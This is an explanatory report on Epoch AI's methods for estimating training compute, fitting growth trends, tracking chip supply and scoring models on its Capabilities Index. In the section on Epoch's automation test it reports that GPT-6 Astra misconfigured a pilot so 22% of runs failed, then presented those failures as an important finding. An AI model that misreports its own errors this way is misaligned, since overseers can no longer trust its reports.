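Epoch tested this method by removing models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, it gave 4.6 times the true figure.

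The method tends to overestimate compute for efficient models because it assumes that good scores come from large training runs. Epoch reduces the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also tells researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. Researchers can easily filter them out using the field that records the estimation method.

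### How Epoch marks its confidence

Each label stands for a 90% confidence interval, so about one value in ten should fall outside it. Epoch adopted this definition in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*.

| Label | Margin either way | Range for a recorded value of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer reported the figure or nearly all the inputs |
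| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Important details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Epoch had to guess the hardware or the training time |

A record stays in the top category if only the utilisation is missing, but a missing number format can move it to a lower one. MedBERT's developers, for example, reported training the medical language model for a week on one chip but didn't give the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

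The "Confident" label applies both to the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, where the two methods agree within about 20%, and to estimates that could be three times too high. Each label also reflects whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, so a model with well-documented compute can get a low rating because nobody knows how much data it used. The notes are more useful than the label for a decision that depends on one model.

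### Estimates that conflict

Epoch's figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, don't agree. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, which Epoch published in September 2025, uses $200 million as a rough cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining, but Epoch added in a note that it expected the true cost to be slightly below Grok 4's, which was around $500 million.

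At Grok 4's ratio of compute to cost, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the figure still on the list. A cost close to Grok 4's would imply six or seven times the listed figure. Differences in chips and prices could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The higher figures are more plausible because a developer can use a lot of compute without a matching gain in benchmark scores.

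Epoch has also overridden a developer's own statement. The start-up Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Given Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold. Epoch instead listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵, the amount Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, because the newer model performed better.

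This is a weak argument, since a newer model can beat an older one with less compute if its developers have found better methods. Epoch later made this point about GPT-5, which it thinks outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. The difference for Inflection-2.5 is 19%, far smaller than the uncertainty in the GPT-4 estimate, but it determines whether the model appears on the list.

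### What training compute leaves out

Epoch's figure covers only the final training run. Developers first run many smaller experiments to find out what works, and some fail. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that AI companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training of models it released. A competitor who learns from OpenAI's results could avoid spending much of the other $4.5 billion.

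An estimate for the final run can also leave out training that comes after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Epoch aims to count all stages, but the figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B covers only pretraining. This omission used to matter little because most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training.

Around September 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which they train through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The model attempts tasks, and the training program rewards successful attempts. Epoch estimated that these techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance, though it based this on limited data and the effect varies by benchmark. Reinforcement learning also tends to use chips less efficiently, because the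 model has to generate its attempts one token at a time. A FLOP count therefore understates the chip time it takes.

Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer a question. Two models with the same training compute can perform very differently if one uses much more computation on each problem. This is why Epoch doesn't estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 without numerical estimates of their training compute.

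A FLOP count doesn't measure improvements in algorithms, which let developers get more from each operation. Epoch also doesn't adjust for number formats, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, even though the 8-bit operation is less precise and usually requires far fewer resources.

A model can also benefit from computation used to train another model. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller Llama models, but Epoch's figure for the 70-billion-parameter version, 6.3 × 10²⁴, covers only the operations in that model's own pretraining. Epoch has asked whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data, but has left the question open. If that compute were included, there would be no obvious way to divide it among all the models that learned from the larger one.

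### How Epoch has responded to secrecy

Epoch first asked developers to disclose more. Its *Please Report Your Compute* announced an opinion piece in a computing journal that urged researchers to report their compute consistently, and offered a calculator to make this easier. The leading companies have mostly not reported compute consistently for their recent models.

Epoch puts a question mark beside speculative values on its charts. It estimated that 33 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP, and named another 22 that it thought were probably below but couldn't rule out. It has also begun to separate the stages of training, and a March 2026 copy of its data on DataHub, a data-sharing site, has a field for compute used after pretraining.

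In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4's, more than a year after the model's release. Companies have probably carried out larger runs since then without publishing enough for an estimate, so the lack of a larger known run is poor evidence that training runs have stopped growing.

Epoch now puts more effort into measuring things that are harder for companies to hide, such as chip sales, data centres and spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates, launched in September 2026, of the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. In November Epoch published an index of how well chips run finished models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also includes an estimate that Anthropic spent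 nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

These totals include the experiments and everyday use that training compute leaves out. But they don't show how much computation went into any one model, which a regulator needs to know to apply a compute threshold.

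## Turning model records into growth rates

A single compute estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or more. A trend fitted to hundreds of estimates can still be fairly precise, because overestimates and underestimates tend to offset each other. Most disagreements about the results come from decisions researchers make before fitting the trend.

### The Three Eras paper

The founders published their first compute trends shortly before they set up Epoch. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled 123 "milestone" models from 1952 to 2022. Each model had to involve learning, have reported experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be important, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onward had had little time to collect citations, so the researchers used their own judgement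 for those models.

They found three trends:

| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, before deep learning | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3× |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3× |

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. The large-scale trend runs alongside the regular deep learning trend and begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" suggests that large companies' budgets let them train models well above the existing trend.

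The break at 2010 is well supported. The trend line changes slope there without a jump, and starting the fit in 2012 instead changes the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The evidence for the 2015 break is weaker. The researchers first picked out the large-scale models by looking at the chart, then chose a cut-off that reproduced their selection. The cut-off was 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date, on a logarithmic scale. They disclosed this and said that they were not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth of large-scale models might be noise.

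These rates are now mainly of historical interest. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months.

### From a chart to a yearly rate

If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The procedure has five steps:

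1. Take the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute, C, and plot it against the publication date.
2. Fit the line log₁₀ C = a + b × t, where t is the date in years. The best line has the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points.
3. Convert the slope into a yearly growth factor, g = 10ᵇ. A slope of 0.643 gives 4.4× a year.
4. Convert that into a doubling time in months, 12 × ln 2 / ln g. For 4.4× a year, this is 12 × 0.693 / 1.482, or 5.6 months.
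5. Put an interval around the slope.

For the last step, Epoch often uses the bootstrap. It draws a new sample at random from the original models, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and fits the line again. After 500 or 1,000 repetitions, the middle 90% of the slopes form a 90% interval. The Three Eras paper also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two in every round, to allow for errors in the estimates.

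The bootstrap measures how much the rate depends on the particular models in the sample. It can't correct a poor choice of sample or an error that changes over time. If Epoch overestimated every model by the same factor, the line would be too high but its slope would be right, whereas overestimating only recent models, whose developers disclose less, would make the slope too steep.

Small differences in the annual growth rate become large within a few years. Over five years, compute that grows 4× a year increases 1,024-fold, while compute that grows 5× a year increases 3,125-fold, about three times as much. Epoch's interval of 4× to 6× a year implies a five-year increase of between 1,024-fold and 7,776-fold.

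Epoch AI captions its chart of notable models since 2010 with a growth rate of 4.4× a year, but the results table under the chart lists 4.7×, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. Both are reasonable summaries of the 428 models, though the higher rate gives almost 40% more compute after five years. Epoch doesn't explain the difference, but the caption may be older than the table.

### Choices that move the answer

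In 2024 Epoch AI fitted the trend in many ways, using more than three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. The fits run to May 2024 unless the table gives another end date.

| Models and period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 | 5.9 months |
| All notable models, from February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 | 5.6 months |
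| Top 10 by compute at release, from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Top 10, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× | 5.9–8.0 | 4.3 months |
| Top 10, after a bend in 2018, without two AlphaGo versions | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Top 10, after a bend in 2018, with them | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1 | 7.0 months |
| Large-scale models by the 2022 cut-off, from 2010 | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0 | 6.4 months |
| Notable language models, from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 | 3.7 months |
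| Top 10 language models, after a bend in mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 | 5.2 months |

The growth rate depends on which models are counted. Language models have the fastest trend, at 9.5× a year, because they started small. They caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and the leading ones then grew about 5× a year. The 9.5× rate mostly reflects this catching up, so it would be a poor basis for a forecast. OpenAI's main GPT models alone grew 10.9× a year, but that rate comes from five models and has an interval of 4× to 63×.

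The estimated growth rate depends on where the fitted line starts and ends. Fitting the top 10 models in June 2020 would have given growth of 6.9× a year, much faster than what followed. A very recent start avoids old trends but leaves too little data. The fit from February 2022 is compatible with growth anywhere between 1.5× and 11.8× a year.

The growth rate depends little on how many models count as the frontier. When Epoch varied the group from the top 5 to the top 20, the rate stayed between 5.15× and 5.44× a year. Using only the largest model is riskier because the result then depends on two points. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train in May 2020 and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, which works out at 4.2× a year.

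Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, lowers the recent top-10 growth rate from 4.2× to 3.3×. Epoch left them out of its preferred fit because they were unusual systems that used most of their compute to simulate games.

The growth rates after 2018 come from a fitted line that changes slope but doesn't jump. Allowing a jump raises the rate from 4.2× to 4.8× without the AlphaGo versions, and from 3.3× to 4.4× with them.

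Epoch summarized these fits by recommending a growth rate of 4× to 5× a year. That range is sensible, but it reflects a judgement about which fits matter and is not the output of any one of them.

### Critics who saw a slowdown

Outside researchers had reached very different growth rates before the Three Eras paper. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found from 15 systems that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled soon afterwards, pointing out that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues replied that both analyses used little data and fitted a single line to two separate trends.

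Lyzhov's comparison now looks doubtful for another reason. It implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but the model list behind Epoch AI's chart of notable models puts it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times lower. By that figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and there was no stall. AlphaGo Zero wouldn't be an outlier either, since the same list shows Google's 2016 translation system using ten times as much. The figure may be lower because Epoch no longer counts the simulated games. If so, the definition of training compute has changed, and the same question of what to count arises for current models that generate their own training data through reinforcement learning.

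Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a stronger case in 2023 that growth had slowed after about 2017. He used Epoch's own data, keeping only the models within 10% of the previous record holder's compute. He then compared a bent line with a straight one using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored better by 32 points, and statisticians usually treat a difference of 10 as strong evidence.

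Epoch AI objected that Lohn's selection rule was sensitive to outliers, but it found a similar bend in its own top 10. Without the two AlphaGo versions, the bent line scored 21 points better than the straight line and beat it in every bootstrap sample. Epoch therefore accepted that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018. It disagreed with Lohn about the years since, finding steady growth of about 4× a year. It suggested, with little confidence, that developers had at first used far less compute than was available and could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

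### How far to trust the current rate

Grok 4 is a fair test of the 2024 recommendation because xAI released it a year later. If training compute had grown 4× a year from GPT-3, the largest model in July 2025 would have used 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5× a year, it would have used 1.2 × 10²⁷. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is between the two and closer to the lower one.

The current rate of 5× a year is harder to check because the largest known training run is still Grok 4's. At 5× a year, the record should have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Undisclosed runs may well have reached that level, but public data don't show whether they did or whether growth slowed. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already used less compute than GPT-4.5, and Transformer reported that Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend. The evidence for growth of 5× a year since 2020 is therefore good up to mid-2025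 but much weaker for 2026.

Splitting the growth in training compute into its causes helps forecast it. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per training run grew 1.7× a year, the length of a run 1.5× and the speed of each chip 1.4×. Those rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, a little below the 4.2× that Epoch measured directly, because many records lack at least one of the three inputs.

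Training time can't keep growing at this rate, because a developer that trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months. It found that training runs for frontier language models had grown 1.4× longer each year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, compute growth would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, if they could get them.

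### Measuring the supply of chips

Epoch's newer datasets measure the supply of computing power instead of individual models.

Epoch estimates how many AI chips each designer sells per quarter from financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It converts the sales into H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same computing power. For example, it estimates that NVIDIA sold 541,000 of its newer B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 (range 461,000 to 638,000), equal to about 1.4 million H100s. When Epoch released the data in January 2026, the total was above 15 million H100-equivalents, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei, so its estimates for Huawei are much rougher than those for NVIDIA.

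**Chip imports.** Since October 2026, Epoch has combined customs records with domestic production to estimate where chips end up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts a large share of the computing power since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. However, customs records miss smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, so one country's records could give a badly wrong total.

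**Data centres.** Epoch uses satellite images and permits to track the construction and power capacity of individual sites. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study, covered only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity.

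That study found that the performance of leading supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. Epoch AI now reports that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Growth may have accelerated, but the newer trend covers only about two years and follows record holders, so a few very large sites could explain the difference.

### Why the supply figures differ

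Epoch has published two growth rates for the world's AI computing power. The first is 3.3× a year for total capacity since 2022. The second, from October 2026, is 2.5× a year for quarterly additions since 2024. The first appears to describe all existing chips, and the second only new ones.

But according to the method note under the 3.3× chart, Epoch AI fitted that line to quarterly sales too. The main difference is the period. The 3.3× figure (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×) covers 2022 to 2025, so it includes 2023, when additions grew about 6× after the launch of ChatGPT. The 2.5× figure leaves out that surge. Bogaart and colleagues mentioned signs of a further slowdown since 2024 but said they were not statistically significant. Epoch AI noted that NVIDIA had reported no sales of its next-generation Rubin chips by the quarter ending in July 2026, so the slower growth may be temporary.

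Total capacity can also grow faster than additions for a while. Adding up the rows of Epoch's sales table, as it stood in January 2026, gives these totals in H100-equivalents:

| Third quarter of | Sold in the quarter | Growth over a year | Sold since January 2022 | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | | 192,000 | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3× | 1.04 million | 5.4× |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5× | 4.98 million | 4.8× |
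| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9× | 16.5 million | 3.3× |

In the year to September 2025, the total grew 3.3× and quarterly sales grew 2.9×. After a surge in sales, the total is still small compared with each new quarter's sales, so it keeps growing quickly even as sales growth slows. If quarterly sales then grow at a steady 2.5× a year, the total's growth rate will gradually fall towards 2.5× too. This makes 2.5× the better starting point for a forecast from 2026 onward.

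The table somewhat overstates growth because Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begins in 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect on its trend minimal, since these companies made up less than 10% of total production at that point. But they account for about a quarter of the sales it lists for the first quarter of 2024, so some of that year's apparent growth comes from wider coverage.

The growth rate also depends on whether the fit includes the final quarter of 2025, for which Epoch had only partial sales. Fitting a line to the 15 quarters up to September 2025 gives growth of about 3.9× a year, and adding the final quarter lowers it to 3.4×. Epoch's 3.3× is much closer to the second result, so its fit may have included the partial quarter, though it may have used a slightly different version of the data.

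Growth in raw computing power also understates growth in the work the chips can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI used its new index of chip performance to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6×.

The supply of chips limits how long training compute can keep growing at 5× a year. A few leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world total for a time by taking a larger share of new chips, and Epoch AI expected Anthropic and OpenAI to do so in 2026. Once they hold a large share, their growth will depend more directly on total production. The industry, already spending close to $1 trillion a year, would then have to build capacity faster to sustain growth of 5× a year.

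### When the text runs out

Epoch has used the same kind of extrapolation to estimate when developers will run out of human writing to train on. Villalobos and colleagues made the first forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They estimated how much text exists and how fast people add to it, then projected the growth of training datasets to find when they would match the supply. They expected developers to use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text sometime between 2030 and 2050.

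In 2024 Epoch revised the forecast. It estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date moved later mainly because developers had since found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and papers, and that a model could keep learning from the same text over several passes.

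Datasets grow so quickly that the range of dates is narrow even though the size of the stock is very uncertain. If they grow 2.5× a year, a stock ten times as large lasts only two and a half years longer. For the same reason, a modest slowdown in dataset growth could delay the date by years.

Progress has continued past the original date for running out of high-quality text, which supports the revision. Datasets have also kept growing. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in April 2025, uses 22 billion parameters for each token, and Epoch AI lists its training compute as 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 22 billion gives about 36 trillion tokens, an eighth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If datasets grew from that size at 2.5× a year, they would reach the full stock in mid-2027.

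Two changes could push the date back. Developers now train partly on text that other models have written, and they spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, which relies on a model's own attempts. The forecast covered neither kind of text, so training could continue even if developers use up the stock of human-written text by 2032.

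## Comparing models' abilities when the tests keep changing

Training compute puts old and new models on the same scale, but no single benchmark can do this for ability. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the top models all score too high for the test to separate them. Researchers then move to harder tests, on which older models would score close to zero. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 therefore seldom have a useful test in common.

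Epoch's benchmarking hub is a public collection of test results. Epoch runs some of the tests itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and uses the same set-up for every model. It collects other results from leaderboards, benchmark creators and AI developers. In October 2025 it launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results into one scale of ability. The index began with nearly 40 benchmarks and now uses 41.

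The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Three of the five authors worked at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Epoch describes the index itself as an independent product to which it has full rights.

### How the scale works

Each model has one unknown number, its ability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve turns them into an expected score between 0 and 1:

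expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but only within a narrow range of ability.

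A computer program estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best reproduce the real scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute. For the paper, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The missing scores do little harm as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

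A made-up example shows how the overlap works. Models A and C have no test in common, but model B has taken both tests.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 50% | Not tested |
| B (2025) | 88% | 12% |
| C (2026) | Not tested | 50% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and set A's ability at 100.

1. A scores 50% on the old test, so that test's difficulty is also 100.
2. A score of 88% corresponds to an ability 20 points above the difficulty, so B is at 120.
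3. A score of 12% corresponds to an ability 20 points below the difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 140.
4. C scores 50% on the new test, so C is at 140.

C is therefore 40 points above A. By the same formula, C would score 98% on the old test and A would score 2% on the new one, so neither test could have measured the gap directly.

The result depends heavily on B. If B's developer had trained it on questions like those in the new test, and B had scored 27% instead of 12%, the new test's difficulty would be estimated at 130. C's estimated ability would then drop to 130 as well, although C had not changed. Epoch's real data contain many linking models, which makes such errors smaller. The program also needs those models to estimate the slopes, which the example assumed.

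The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, because doubling every gap and halving every slope would give the same expected scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best fit. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are of little help in estimating its ability. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch could now estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities rest on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability.

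### What a point means

The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. On any one benchmark, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by the expected failure rate) by a fixed factor, about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI also compares the index with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete at a set success rate. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, so by this rule it could handle tasks nearly 30 times as long. But the rule is based on models released by 2025 and may not hold so far beyond them.

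The table shows some scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, with Fable 5.2's November score added.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
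| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | Not in the September data |

Claude Fable 5 set a record in June by less than a point, but its uncertainty interval overlaps almost entirely with GPT-5.5 Pro's, so the two are best treated as tied.

### An apparent speed-up in 2024

Ho and colleagues used the scale to look for a change in the pace of progress. They fitted a line with one bend to the abilities of models that set a record on release, and the program placed the bend in April 2024. Before then, ability rose by 0.352 of the paper's units per year, and afterwards by 0.689. Judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on each scale, one of those units equals about 24 ECI points, so the pace went from roughly 8 points a year to 16.

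They had decided to count a speed-up only if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. The April 2024 speed-up narrowly missed that threshold, with a ratio of 1.95. When they ran the test on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still wrongly detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average, so the April 2024 result is weak evidence on its own.

Later models strengthened the case. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared record-setting reasoning models with record-setting non-reasoning models. The frontier had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The trend line for reasoning models also starts almost five points above the line for non-reasoning models, so reasoning seems to have brought a one-off jump as well as faster growth.

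The paper dates the speed-up to five months before the first reasoning model, but a date fitted to so few models could easily be wrong by that much. A more serious problem is that Epoch's benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as the paper acknowledges. Reasoning models are especially good at both, so some of the speed-up may be specific to those skills.

Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of even the faster trend. That trend put the expected score for early November 2026 at about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next model to set a record, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the range. However, Epoch calculated the trend before the switch to Bayesian scoring, and Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that Fable 5.2's result was only one data point.

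The scale also helps researchers estimate how much developers gain from better methods, which can't be measured by counting FLOP. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with compute alone, since the models within each family share a training recipe. They attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, but results from the three families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

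### Where the index can mislead

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but it can only include those with scores between 0 and 1, which rules out rankings based on head-to-head votes. The method uses each benchmark's average score, not the results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give its questions twice the weight. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so nearly all the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

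New results can also change old scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra a score of 166, but by 11 November it was 169. The Bayesian method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so added test results may explain some of the rise. Anyone who cites an ECI score should give the date and compare models only within one version of the data.

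An AI company can publish only the results that flatter its model. It can also choose the prompts, the tools and the amount of computation the model uses for each answer, all of which affect the score. Epoch's own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the problem because they include bad results as well as good ones. But they can't prevent a company from training a model specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leading closed ones than the index suggests.

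A model's ability can vary by field. When Astra led the index with 166, Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 164, but Lee found that Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics. Epoch calculates each field's score from the benchmarks in that field and puts it on the general scale, so Astra's 170 means that it does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 170.

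The unevenness follows a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch, analysed nearly the same data and found that two numbers explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general ability, and he called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

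Even so, a single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It is much more useful for following the frontier over several years than for choosing between two leading models.

### A test on Epoch's own work

All the benchmarks in the index need tasks that researchers can score consistently, which leaves out much of what people do at work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a different kind of test. It grew out of an experiment in which Anson Ho, one of Epoch's founders, gave AI agents some of his own tasks, and the agents failed all of them.

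The larger test uses five categories of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to find the relevant background, use tools and hand in finished work. Epoch grades the work against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements met, and only 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

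In the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with 65%. What they missed often made the work unusable. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, although it had many examples to follow. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement.

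*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the ECI.

A model can therefore top the index and still fall short of what an employer needs. It is less clear how far this applies to other kinds of work, because the tasks come from one small research organisation, whose staff also set the standard. A score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because some requirements are much easier than others.

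Scores from different rounds may not be comparable, because Epoch can drop tasks that models have mastered, as it did with a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually complete in one try. Dropping these tasks keeps the test useful for finding what models still can't do, but it also means the average score could stay flat while models improve.

An overall score on professional tasks can also hide uneven abilities. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first even though they found it bad at software engineering. An employer who mainly needs software engineering could therefore reasonably choose a lower-ranked model.

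## Using Epoch's figures in law, forecasting and grantmaking

Several governments have written training compute into their AI rules, and Epoch is one of the main outside sources of compute estimates. The drafting documents don't show that Epoch's data produced those rules, but its work does appear in the guidance that followed the EU's law, in forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and in planning by Epoch's main funder.

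### The compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first one, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

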